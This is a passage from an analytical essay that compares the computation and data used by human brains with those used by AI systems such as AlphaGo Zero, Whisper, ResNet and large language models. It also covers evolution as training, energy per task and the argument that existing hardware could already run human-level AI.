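Performance can be matched more closely for narrow skills, although most of the figures for people are rough. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, took more than 1e23 FLOP. If a professional Go player has practised for 10,000 hours (3.6e7 seconds) using a tenth of the brain, at 1e14 FLOP/s, the total is 3.6e21 FLOP. The ratio of the player's computation to AlphaGo Zero's is then at most about 0.04. AlphaGo Zero became much stronger than any professional, and a program that stopped at human level would have needed less computation. The human figure also leaves out the practice of the thousands of children who study Go seriously for each one who reaches the top.

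For speech, we can compare a child with Whisper. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 12, which is about 11,000 hours of talk at 150 words a minute. If listening uses 2% of the brain's computation, the child's brain performs 8e20 FLOP for listening in those hours. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings, about 62 times as many, and went through them two to three times. Each second of audio takes three times as much computation in training as in use, so training Whisper Large took about 1.7e21 FLOP. The child's brain therefore uses about 0.5 times as much computation as the training did.

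That result follows from the ratio of 220 for using the ability. Whisper processed 62 times as much speech, went through it 2.5 times, and used three times as much computation per hour of speech in training as in use. Dividing 220 by (62 × 2.5 × 3) also gives about 0.5. Whisper's advantage at runtime disappears in training because it needs so much more speech to learn.

The result is different for vision, where by this estimate a two-year-old has used about nine times as much computation as it took to train the image network ResNet-152. A two-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had 3.2e7 seconds of seeing. If we again use V1's 3e12 FLOP/s for the brain, that comes to 9e19 FLOP, compared with about 1e19 for ResNet-152. The child has also seen more images, about 300 million at ten a second, whereas the standard set for training image networks has only 1.3 million photographs.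 But the child's images are mostly near-copies of one another and hardly any come with a name, while a person had labelled every one of the network's photographs. Their abilities also differ, since the network can identify more breeds of dog but the child is better at recognising a cup from an odd angle.

| Ability | Brain FLOP | Machine FLOP | Compute ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (Grok 4) | 1e24 | 5e26 | 0.002 | 0.00002 to 0.2 |
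| Go (AlphaGo Zero) | 3.6e21 | over 1e23 | below 0.04 | 0.0002 to 6 |
| Transcribing speech (Whisper Large) | 8e20 | 1.7e21 | 0.5 | 0.002 to 90 |
| Naming objects (ResNet-152) | 9e19 | 1e19 | 9 | 0.05 to 1,800 |

Walking doesn't fit in the table. Suppose engineers train a four-legged robot's controller on 150 million simulated steps. At 50 steps a second, this is 3 million seconds, or five weeks of practice. A foal stands and walks within hours of its birth, before it could have learned much, so most of its ability must come from the way its nervous system grows. Any equivalent of the robot's training took place during the evolution of the foal's ancestors.

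### The words a child hears and the words a model reads

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A sample-efficient learner can still use a lot of computation, for example by going over each experience many times.

The gap between the data AI and people learn from is most striking for language. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which makes roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he describes as close to a millionfold difference. The largest published total for an open model is about 40 trillion tokens, for Llama 4 Scout, which would make the gap 200,000-fold.

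A much smaller number comes from a May 2026 conversation among four leaders of Google's Gemini project, one of whom estimated that human learning is a thousand times as efficient as that of current language models. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* attributes the estimate to Noam Shazeer, but its speaker labels are unreliable (it gives the same joke about twins to two people), and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist at the time, was also in the conversation. The speaker compared the billion words a person might hear in a lifetime with the "trillions and trillions" in a model's training. Taking forty trillion for the model gives a ratio of 40,000, so the thousandfold estimate is either very loose or allows for the model knowing more than any one person.

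The gap in data is far wider than the gap in computation because the brain performs more computation for each word. Dividing the brain's 1e24 FLOP by 200 million words gives 5e15 FLOP per word. If Grok 4 trained on 40 trillion tokens, it used about 1.3e13 FLOP per token, or roughly 1/400 as much. Most of the brain's operations have nothing to do with words, but the comparison suggests people may need less data partly because they process it more thoroughly.

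Games show a similar gap. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned from 971,000 recorded human games, or about 18 years of play. It then played against versions of itself for 44 days on many machines at once. This came to 4.2e11 seconds of game time, or 13,300 years, according to a 2026 post on LessWrong. A person can become competitive with well under a year of game time.

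### How much of the gap is real

The LessWrong post argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. The network usually starts with random weights, while the person starts with years of experience. On this view, someone who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, and uses those hours to adapt that knowledge to a car.

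A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues supports this. They removed the cues that people rely on from a simple video game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and collects a key. Some versions replaced the recognisable objects with plain blocks. Others used a background that hid which surfaces a player could stand on, or turned the screen on its side. When the researchers masked the main visual cues together, the time people needed rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and their exploration became close to random. Masking the objects' identities had little effect on a learning program, because it started with no knowledge of what things like ladders are for.

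Machines also do better when researchers aim for sample efficiency. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15 of them. It failed at games that need long exploration before any reward, scoring about 100 on *Private Eye*, where people score nearly 70,000.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, doubts that such results narrow the gap much. EfficientZero V2 learns more from its two hours by replaying them many times. People can replay memories too, but they take in nothing new while doing so, and that time is already counted in their waking hours. Byrnes also proposes what he considers a fairer driving test, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with unlimited books and videos, and then 30 hours in a real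 car. He thinks no existing program would learn to drive as well as a person this way, because otherwise car companies would have taken this much easier route. The post's author replied that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 might do it with about two years of varied driving, and gave this a 60% chance.

Patel estimates that self-driving systems use three to four orders of magnitude more data than a teenager to learn to drive, even when the teenager's whole life counts as training. That holds for Tesla but not obviously for Waymo. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,500 times the teenager's total. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, which is only 70 times the teenager's total at the same speed, although the company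 also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither company's mileage is an exact measure of the data its network learned from.

#### Counting what a child sees

A child's words come with sights, sounds and touch, and a text-only model gets none of these. The LessWrong post estimates how much information reaches a child's brain through the eyes by the age of 12. Each of the million or so fibres in an optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second. The two eyes see mostly the same scene, so together they provide only about 1.2 times as much information as one:

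**1e6 fibres × 10 bits/s × 1.2 × 2e8 waking seconds = 2.4e15 bits**

Forty trillion tokens of text contain about 1.6e14 bits once we allow for how predictable text is. By this measure, the child receives 15 times as much information as the model, instead of hundreds of thousands of times less.

People born blind are the best evidence against this explanation of the gap. Byrnes thinks that more than 99% of the data entering a sighted person's brain is visual, yet blind people are just as intelligent as everyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence. The missing data clearly isn't essential. But these people still have touch and movement, and even a deafblind child can act on the world and find out what happens, which a model trained on a fixed body of text can't do.

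#### The effect of size

Larger networks learn more from each example, and the brain is very large. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses are at least 20 times the 5 trillion parameters that Patel guesses for a leading model. A formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022 shows how much extra size could help:

**error = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28**

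N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. The second term is the error due to limited model size, and the third is the error due to limited data. When a developer splits a fixed amount of computation between model size and data to minimize the total error, the size term is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large without raising the total error. It could therefore reach the same error with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data.

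Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that size can't explain a gap of thousands or more. The formula is evidence against the simplest version of the argument from size. But the researchers fitted it to one kind of network, trained on each text about once, so it is weak evidence about a brain-sized network that learns in another way.

Patel's most persuasive point is that if a model's first trillions of tokens only make up for a poor start, the model should learn new skills about as easily as an educated adult once its initial training is over. In one respect it does, since a good model can often use an unfamiliar notation after a single example in its input. But developers who want lasting competence in a new line of work still pay hundreds of experts for examples and marking schemes, and have the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. An adult who already programs can learn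 another programming language with far less teaching.

The figure of 200,000 therefore exaggerates how much better the brain's learning method is, because it leaves out almost everything a child learns without words. Some gap remains even between experienced learners, but nobody has measured it on a task equally new to both.

### Whether evolution counts as training

When Shazeer gave the thousandfold estimate, his colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu objected that people are "pre-trained" through evolution. If so, counting only the 1e24 FLOP of one lifetime leaves out nearly all of the training.

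The best-known estimate of evolution's computation comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the world. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out how she derived it. Neurons appeared about a billion years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. Around 1e21 animals with neurons were alive at any time, and the average one had about as much brain as a tiny worm, which needs 1e4 FLOP/s:

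**1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP**

A billion years is closer to 3e16 seconds, but this threefold error is small compared with the uncertainty in the other two inputs. Dividing 1e41 by Grok 4's training compute gives 2e14, so the machine used 200 trillion times less computation than biology if evolution is counted, although the brain has a 500-fold advantage if it is not.

Cotra meant the figure as a soft upper limit, because she reasoned that human engineers should be able to search for intelligence at least as efficiently as natural selection did. She gave it a weight of only 10% in her forecast. Marius Hobbhahn would cut that to 3%, because evolution is a very inefficient way to search.

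Other critics think the estimate is too low. Jennifer Lin pointed out that anyone rerunning evolution would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in. Nuño Sempere estimated that this would take between 5e27 and 4e29 FLOP or more, which would barely change the total, while simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 1e60 FLOP. The molecular figure has the same fault as counting a protein's atoms as computation. Ege Erdil argued that Earth may have been unusually lucky, because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to make the estimate. A typical planet might need up to a million times as much computation, or 1e47 FLOP.

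Erdil also made an estimate that doesn't depend on the number of worms. He took all the energy Earth has received from the Sun and calculated how much computation it could power at the theoretical limit of efficiency, which came to 1e45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of a human body instead and got 2e40 FLOP. This is close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since sunlight also drives the weather and warms the sea.

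All these totals measure the computation evolution used, and very little of it went into improving brains. Most of the 1e41 is computation that worms' nervous systems did while finding food, and most of those worms have no human descendants. Each life also provides almost no information for natural selection. A worm's nervous system may perform billions of operations, but they affect the next generation only through which genes its offspring carry.

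#### What a genome can hold

A genome is also too small to contain a trained brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter holds two bits and the whole genome holds 6e9 bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which allows a full byte per letter.) Storing even one bit for each of 1e14 synapses would take about 17,000 times as much space. Shazeer made the same point in reply to Kavukcuoglu, saying that our "source code" is quite small.

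Evolution must therefore have provided something more compact than a set of trained connections. Patel suggests that it found good settings for the learning process and the drives that steer it, such as hunger, curiosity and the wish for company. Genes can also specify a lot of wiring with a few rules. A rule that one type of cell connects to another can produce millions of synapses, which is presumably how a foal is able to walk. But no genome contains the vocabulary of English or the rules of chess, so a person has to learn those within a lifetime.

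A short program can take an enormous search to find. The closest equivalent in AI to evolution's search is the decades of research that produced today's networks and training methods, including the failed experiments and the researchers' own thinking. It therefore makes more sense to compare evolution with that research, and a lifetime with a single training run. If we count evolution for people, we should also count it for language models, because they learn from text that evolved brains wrote. We should use the lifetime figure of 1e24 for the ratio with Grok 4, though a newborn starts with a better design than random weights.

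### One education, many copies

As Moravec pointed out about robots, any trained model can be copied, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. Training Grok 4 took as many operations as the brains of 500 people together perform by their early thirties. If a model trained with that much computation did the work of 5 million people, its training would come to 1e20 FLOP for each of them, a ten-thousandth of what a person's brain performs in a lifetime.

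Using a model also soon takes more computation than training it. If each answer takes 1e15 FLOP, the earlier estimate for a language model's chess move, then 500 billion answers take as much computation as training did. At 10 billion answers a day, the model reaches that number in 50 days. *Jeff Dean on AI's Future* (2026), a summary of an interview with Dean, reports that about 90% of machine-learning computation in data centres now goes to running models. At that ratio, training adds only about 11% to the computation of each use.

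Sample efficiency matters less to a developer for the same reason. Patel imagines a person who has to read every public program on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for such an education, because the student would be old by the end and could then work on only one project at a time. A model's developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

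A network can learn skills from networks of a different size. The Transcript Desk describes an early Google project in which researchers trained 50 image networks on 300 million pictures, with separate specialists for subjects such as cars and wild animals. They then trained a single network to imitate all 50, and it became more accurate than one trained on the pictures alone. Developers now use this method, called distillation, to transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one that takes less computation to run.

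Teaching is the closest people come to copying a learned ability. A book can save a student from repeating centuries of discovery, but it contains only what its author could put into words. The student still has to spend years turning that knowledge into skill, and most of the skill is lost when the student dies.

Copying has limits. Developers often replace a leading model within a year, so they have less time to recover its training cost than an employer has to recover the cost of training a graduate. A model's weights also usually stay fixed after release. If one copy learns how a company files its invoices, the other copies don't, and that copy loses the information after the job unless a developer saves it in notes or retrains the model. Dean considers continual learning a major unsolved problem, partly because a model that changes during use is hard to test for safety. A new employee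 needs far fewer examples and keeps learning on the job. People therefore keep their advantage longest in work that differs between workplaces and changes faster than developers can retrain a model.

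## Whether the ratios show a consistent gap

The table lists the main ratios and their ranges. It omits protein structure because those ratios compare the program with a simulation or laboratory work. Machines haven't yet mastered the tasks in the last two rows, so those ratios compare the computation each side uses now.

| Comparison | Task share | Compute ratio | Range | How well the machine matches |
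|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: Stockfish 8 on a 486 | 10% | 1.4 million | 7,000 to 280 million | Kasparov's rating, judging by games between programs |
| Steady walking: cat and Go1 | 1% | 5,000 | 25 to 1 million | Steady gait only |
| Noisy speech: Whisper Base | 2% | 2,200 | 12 to 400,000 | Equal to volunteers |
| Drone racing: pilot and Delft drone | 10% | 1,700 | 6 to 470,000 | Beats champions on a known track |
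| Varied speech: Whisper Large | 2% | 220 | 1.2 to 40,000 | Close to professionals |
| Labelling photographs: GoogLeNet | 0.3% | 100 | 0.6 to 18,000 | Close to a person, for 1,000 categories |
| Sorting pictures: bee and small network | A third | 24 | 0.1 to 4,000 | Roughly equal on one test |
| Walking: fly's nerve cord and Go1 | Whole cord | 5 | 0.04 to 700 | Steady gait only |
| Flying by sight: bee and Delft drone | Whole brain | 0.2 | 0.001 to 40 | Faster, but sees far less |
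| Handling objects: GR00T N1.5 | 10% | 20 | 0.1 to 4,000 | Well short of a person |
| Understanding scenes: large AI model | 10% | 0.4 | 0.002 to 120 | About half of the questions |

In eight of the first nine rows, the machine uses less computation than biology by the central estimate, but the whole range lies above 1 in only five of them.

### A constant factor

The simplest pattern would be a constant ratio, such as machines needing 500 times fewer operations than brains on every task. The human rows are the best place to look for one because they all use the same whole-brain estimate.

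Excluding chess, the four human rows with a matched task have ratios from 100 to 2,200, with a geometric mean of about 500. Each task share could be wrong by a factor of ten, so all four ratios could easily reflect the same true factor. That factor would be about 5 instead of 500 if the brain runs at 1e13 FLOP/s rather than 1e15.

Chess doesn't fit a constant gap, because its ratio is 2,600 times the mean of the other four. Cutting its task share from 10% to 1% would still leave the ratio at 260 times that mean. We could leave chess out because brains didn't evolve to play it, but then the constant would cover only perception and movement. The chess ratio also depends heavily on the program. Using Deep Blue instead of Stockfish would reduce it to about 13, the lowest of the five.

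The insects don't fit either, since their three ratios have a geometric mean of about 3. A human brain does roughly 77,000 times as much computation as a bee's, but GoogLeNet uses only about 100 times as much per picture as the small network that best matches the bee. The comparison is loose because the two picture tests aren't equally hard, but it suggests that most of a large brain's extra computation goes into abilities that a labelling test doesn't measure.

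### Broader tasks, smaller ratios

Another possibility is that the machine's advantage shrinks as the task gets broader. The human rows roughly follow that order, from chess at the top to understanding scenes at the bottom. But nobody has a measure of breadth, and it's easy to make a ranking fit the ratios after seeing them.

Comparing a narrow and a broad task within one domain is a better test. The ratio was 2,400 for moving a humanoid robot's body with the largest SONIC controller and 20 for using its hands with GR00T. The second task uses an estimated ten times as much of a person's brain, but about 1,300 times as much machine computation. In vision, the ratio fell from 100 for labelling a photograph to 0.4 for answering questions about a scene.

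Both pairs fit the pattern, but two pairs are a small sample, and the broad machines are also newer. Engineers have had decades to make chess programs more efficient and only a few years to work on robots that follow written instructions. Deep Blue, the first machine to beat the world chess champion, shows how much that time matters, because its ratio was only about 13 even though chess was as narrow a task in 1997 as it is now. The ratios for broad tasks may be low partly because the first machines to succeed at a task are usually inefficient.

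Another possibility is that the ratios reflect only the choice of task and machine. Stockfish on the 486 uses about 100,000 times less computation than Deep Blue, and the image networks in the vision comparison differ by a factor of 2,600. Choices like these could produce the whole 22-fold spread among the four human rows. I think the ratio probably shrinks as tasks get broader, because the machine's computation grew much faster than the brain's in both pairs, but there is little evidence for this.

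### A large language model beside the brain

Language models offer a test outside the five domains, and they are the broadest machines available. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish the number of parameters each token uses. The model's rate while writing is then:

**FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second**

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives the sizes of its V4 models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the size of a newer model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model. The table uses an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second for all of these models.

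| Model | Total parameters | Active when writing | FLOP/s | 1e15 ÷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 2.6e12 | 380 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 3.2e12 | 310 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.8e12 | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.1e13 | 48 |

(DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has a 196-billion-parameter memory, which the total leaves out.)

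The assumed speed is realistic. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports 89 tokens a second for a single user on four AMD accelerator cards. With 64 users, the same machine produced 1,327 tokens a second in total, or about 21 for each user. The ratio should use the computation for one conversation, because a single set of chips can run many conversations at once. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, imagines one model on one cluster talking as a hundred virtual friends.

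Comparing each token with earlier ones adds little to the computation per token in the newest designs. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more computation per token with a million tokens of context than with 4,000.

These models can do many tasks while computing at a small fraction of the brain's estimated rate. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on standard tests of agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) and estimates that it can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. The company says the model still falls short on images and on scientific work that needs expert knowledge. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models can handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open models are about 4.4 months behind.

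The total computation for a job depends on how long the job takes as well as the rate. A person who writes 30 words a minute takes 25 minutes to write 750 words, or about 1,000 tokens. If writing uses a tenth of the brain, this takes 1.5e17 FLOP. The model's total depends on how much it reasons before writing. For the agent in the last row, we assume the job is an hour of programming for a person, and that the model reads 100,000 new tokens and writes 30,000.

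| Job | Brain FLOP | Ratio, V4.1-Flash | Ratio, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750-word answer, written at once | 1.5e17 | 4,700 | 720 |
| Same answer after 20,000 tokens of reasoning | 1.5e17 | 220 | 34 |
| One-hour programming job | 3.6e17 | 140 | 13 |

Long reasoning removes about 95% of the model's advantage in the first row. If the agent fails half the time and has to start again, its ratio halves. Every figure here could be wrong by a factor of about 200 in either direction, so Kimi K3's ratio for the programming job could be anywhere from 0.07 to 2,600. The central figures for reasoned work lie between those for single-purpose machines and those for scene-understanding models, as we'd expect if breadth lowers the ratio.

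### Kidneys, solar panels and chips

Paul Christiano looked for a consistent gap by comparing engineered devices with their biological counterparts. He estimated that the engineered devices typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass for the same performance.

His dialysis machine, for example, draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages roughly 170 watts. The kidneys it replaces use perhaps half a watt, so the machine uses about 340 times as much energy. Some of his other estimates were:

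| Device | Measure | Engineered version |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Robot movement | Energy use | 100 times worse |
| Camera sensor | Performance for a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| V100 chip | Operations per joule | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Share of sunlight captured | Somewhat better |
| Solar panel | Time to repay the energy used to make it | 10,000 times worse |

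He started with estimates of 5e13 FLOP/s at 300 watts for the chip and 1e15 FLOP/s at 20 watts for the brain, which would make the brain about 300 times as energy-efficient. He cut this to about 30 times because the chip moves more data per operation and uses more precise numbers, and because the brain may do fewer operations than he assumed.

The survey mattered because Ajeya Cotra's forecast used similar reasoning to connect the brain's computation with what powerful AI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that she estimated a 50% chance of such AI by 2052. Critics doubt that a gap measured on kidneys and solar panels is relevant to intelligence. In December 2025 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reopened the dispute in a LessWrong thread, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. One commenter defended Cotra's approach on the grounds that people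 had tried this style of reasoning on a few known cases and it "kinda sorta works", but called the support for a near-constant difference "very small and fragile".

The same commenter wanted a fixed rule for choosing the measure. The choice matters because the solar panel beats a leaf by one measure and is 10,000 times worse by another. The gap also changes with time. By Christiano's figures, a home processor from 2000 performed 2.5e7 FLOP per joule, and the V100 is about 6,700 times better. Dialysis machines can hardly have improved that much, so if the gaps for processors and dialysis machines are similar now, they were very different in 2000.

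The commenter also sketched a theory that would predict a constant gap. If evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible design, their progress may depend mainly on how hard they have searched, whatever the device. But engineers have searched much harder for better chips than for better dialysis machines, so the theory doesn't obviously predict the same gap for both. A larger sample would help, but AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, which lists 32 problems to compare, from hovering to adhesiveness, has no results yet.

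### Energy per operation and per finished task

Christiano's result and the compute ratios can both be right, because the energy a task takes depends on both the number of operations and the energy each one uses.

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates that AI hardware in 2026 gets about 1e12 FLOP per joule in real use, after accounting for the energy used by memory, networks and cooling. The brain gets 5e13 to 5e15 FLOP per joule, and the lower figure corresponds to 1e15 FLOP/s. At that lower figure, the machine uses 50 times as much energy per operation as the brain, so it needs a compute ratio above 50 to finish the task with less energy.

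Whisper Large passes this test. At 1e12 FLOP per joule, it uses 0.09 joules for each second of speech, while 2% of a 20-watt brain uses 0.4 joules. Image classifiers should pass it too, but hardware in use can be far less efficient. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, lists 0.0079 watt-hours, or 28 joules, for classifying one image. A person who recognises a picture in half a second with 1% of the brain uses 0.1 joules. At 1e12 FLOP per joule, 28 joules would be enough for several times as much computation as even CoAtNet-7 needs. The experimenters processed one image at a time, so the chip probably spent most of that energy on something other than arithmetic.

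It is safer to compare energy per finished task directly, because we know the brain's power much better than its FLOP/s. The last column shows how long a 20-watt brain could run on the same energy:

| Task | Watt-hours | Range | Brain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.99 | 1 minute |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1 to 34 | 14 minutes |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60 to 290 | 7.5 hours |
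| A developer's day of coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200 to 5,900 | 4.5 days |

A person would usually need more than a minute to write the short answer, so the chatbot probably uses less energy than the person's brain. A coding agent uses more energy than the brain unless the job would take a person most of a working day. The agent figures are the least reliable in the table because Bahi takes them from two people's usage logs and from estimates of the energy per token.

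These energy figures don't show a constant gap either, and they vary with the hardware. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured AI models on Nvidia's B200 chips at their most efficient settings. Problem solving took 4,625 joules (about 1.3 watt-hours) per response on average, which is 25 times as much as conversation but well below Bahi's figure for a reasoning answer. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) estimates 1.8 to 1.9 watt-hours per correct answer for models in data centres and 7.8 to 17 for models on a desktop computer. A data centre processes many requests together, so they share the energy, while the desktop runs one at a time.

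Counting the brain's full 20 watts for the time it works on a task may overstate the energy the task takes. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the brain's energy use hardly changes between activities. The extra energy for the task could therefore be a small part of the total. On the other hand, counting only the brain leaves out the energy needed by the person's body, which is several times as much.

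Machines lose this advantage if they simulate the brain's cells instead of just performing the same tasks. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a simulation of a circuit of spiking neurons on Graphcore's AI chips, in which delivering one spike to one neuron took 13 billionths of a joule. If a brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and each carries 0.3 spikes a second, it uses 20,000 to 200,000 times less energy per delivered spike, even if we attribute its whole 20 watts to spikes. Chiel and colleagues cite an estimate that a still more detailed simulation of the human brain would need orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year.

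### Why the machines' counts are low

Specialisation probably explains much of the gap for perception and movement. If real brains need as few cells for a task as the bee model needed to tell faces apart, most of a region's cells may contribute nothing to the task we test, but the ratio still includes their computation.

Chips also have exact and reliable parts. A synapse often fails to pass on a spike, so a brain may have to average many noisy signals. Halving random noise this way takes four times as many neurons, because the noise falls only with the square root of the number of signals. This difference in reliability helps explain the ratios for chess and arithmetic, where one small error can ruin the result. It explains less about perception and language, because neural networks can work with imprecise numbers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, stores most of its weights in four bits each.

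Fast serial steps matter most when each step depends on the one before. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond to a signal, so a brain can perform only about a hundred serial steps in half a second. A 486 processor can perform tens of millions in that time, so it can prune its search as it goes. A brain has to do much more of its work in parallel, including work that turns out to be useless. This may be why chess has by far the highest ratio.

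A machine also doesn't have to grow or maintain itself. Chiel and colleagues describe how the brain spends energy on pumping ions across cell membranes, rebuilding connections and feeding the support cells that clear away debris. A factory builds a chip once, and the chip doesn't have to work while it is being built. But the estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s covers signalling and leaves out most of this upkeep, so the upkeep does more to explain the brain's energy use than to explain its operation count.

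The last explanation is how we selected the cases. We took tasks that machines could already do well, then picked one of the machines that used less computation. Christiano's survey has a similar problem. He notes that an artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the real one would often be useless, so nobody builds it and it is never included in the comparison.

Selection can't explain why a particular machine needs so little computation, but it can make low counts look more typical than they are. The table includes two tasks that machines haven't mastered, understanding scenes and handling objects, and their ratios are among the lowest for people. So the 500-fold average for perception and movement is a poor guide to tasks machines still can't do.

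## The hardware-overhang argument: could existing computers already suffice?

A hardware overhang exists if there are already enough computers to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone writes the software. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives this definition and explains that a large number of these systems would then probably exist as soon as one did. If the software were written while suitable hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for a time.

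The idea is older than this definition. The LessWrong wiki entry *Computing Overhang* lists among its references a 2012 paper on the "intelligence explosion" by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. The entry also cites a 2010 report by US presidential advisers. According to that report, solving a standard production-planning problem became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of only about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000.

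People now use the term in several ways. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when its author asked friends what the term meant, they most often answered that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post recommends avoiding the term or defining it at each use. Its best candidate for a standard definition is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. Most of the argument below is about running an AI, which needs far less hardware than training one.

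### The steps of the argument

1. The human brain does the equivalent of at most some number of FLOP/s, such as 1e15.
2. Machines have matched several of the brain's abilities with fewer operations.
3. General intelligence will turn out to be like those abilities.
4. With the right software, human-level AI could therefore run on existing hardware, perhaps on a single graphics card.

The weakest form of the conclusion, that some existing computer is fast enough, is close to certain. Fugaku's 4e17 FLOP/s exceeds 1e17, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain. There is also enough hardware for many copies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the AI chips Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had as much computing power as 2 million H100s. At peak speed that is about 2e21 FLOP/s, enough for 2 million brains at 1e15 FLOP/s each, or 20,000 to 200 million over Carlsmith's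 range.

The single-card claim is much stronger. An RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, does about 8.3e13 FLOP/s. If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, an AI has to use one-twelfth as many operations as the brain to fit on the card. If the brain runs at 1e17, the AI has to use 1/1,200 as many. If the brain runs at 1e13, the card has eight times the computation needed, and the argument works without steps 2 and 3.

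### Byrnes's case for one graphics card

Steven Byrnes argues in detail in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that a single graphics card could suffice. He gives a 75% chance that a PC with one RTX 4090 could run, at human speed, an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate assumes people have had three years to make the method efficient after it becomes widely known.

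Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's estimate that 1e13 to 1e15 spikes cross the brain's synapses each second. He lowers the top figure to 1e14 because he thinks the brain has about 1e14 synapses rather than 1e15, and that a typical synapse carries closer to 0.1 spikes a second than 1. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike, and Byrnes uses 1, which gives 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s.

Byrnes considers even this far too high, because it is the computation needed to imitate neurons. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies two numbers takes a laptop orders of magnitude more work than multiplying them directly. His other example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a chip that ran at about 3 MHz. One programmer needed a 3 GHz computer to imitate it perfectly, but rougher imitations played the same games on 25 MHz machines.

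Byrnes would divide by perhaps 100 to account for this, but he doesn't justify the number. He therefore treats 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. Dividing by both his factor of 100 and the compute ratios for speech or vision would count the same saving twice, because those ratios already measure how much less compute a machine needs than a simulation of the brain tissue.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate is much lower. Byrnes quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on an Intel 286, a chip from 1982. Yudkowsky also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually ran such a mind on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to work out how.

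Byrnes found no written derivation of these claims, and the 286 looks too slow even to process video. A feed of 300 by 300 pixels at 20 frames a second contains 1.8 million pixels a second, and a 286 runs one to three million instructions a second. A 1995 home computer ran perhaps 200 million instructions a second, a tenth of what Kroko, the smallest speech recogniser in the speech comparison, needs to keep up with a speaker. No existing program shows that better programming would make up the difference, though centuries of it might.

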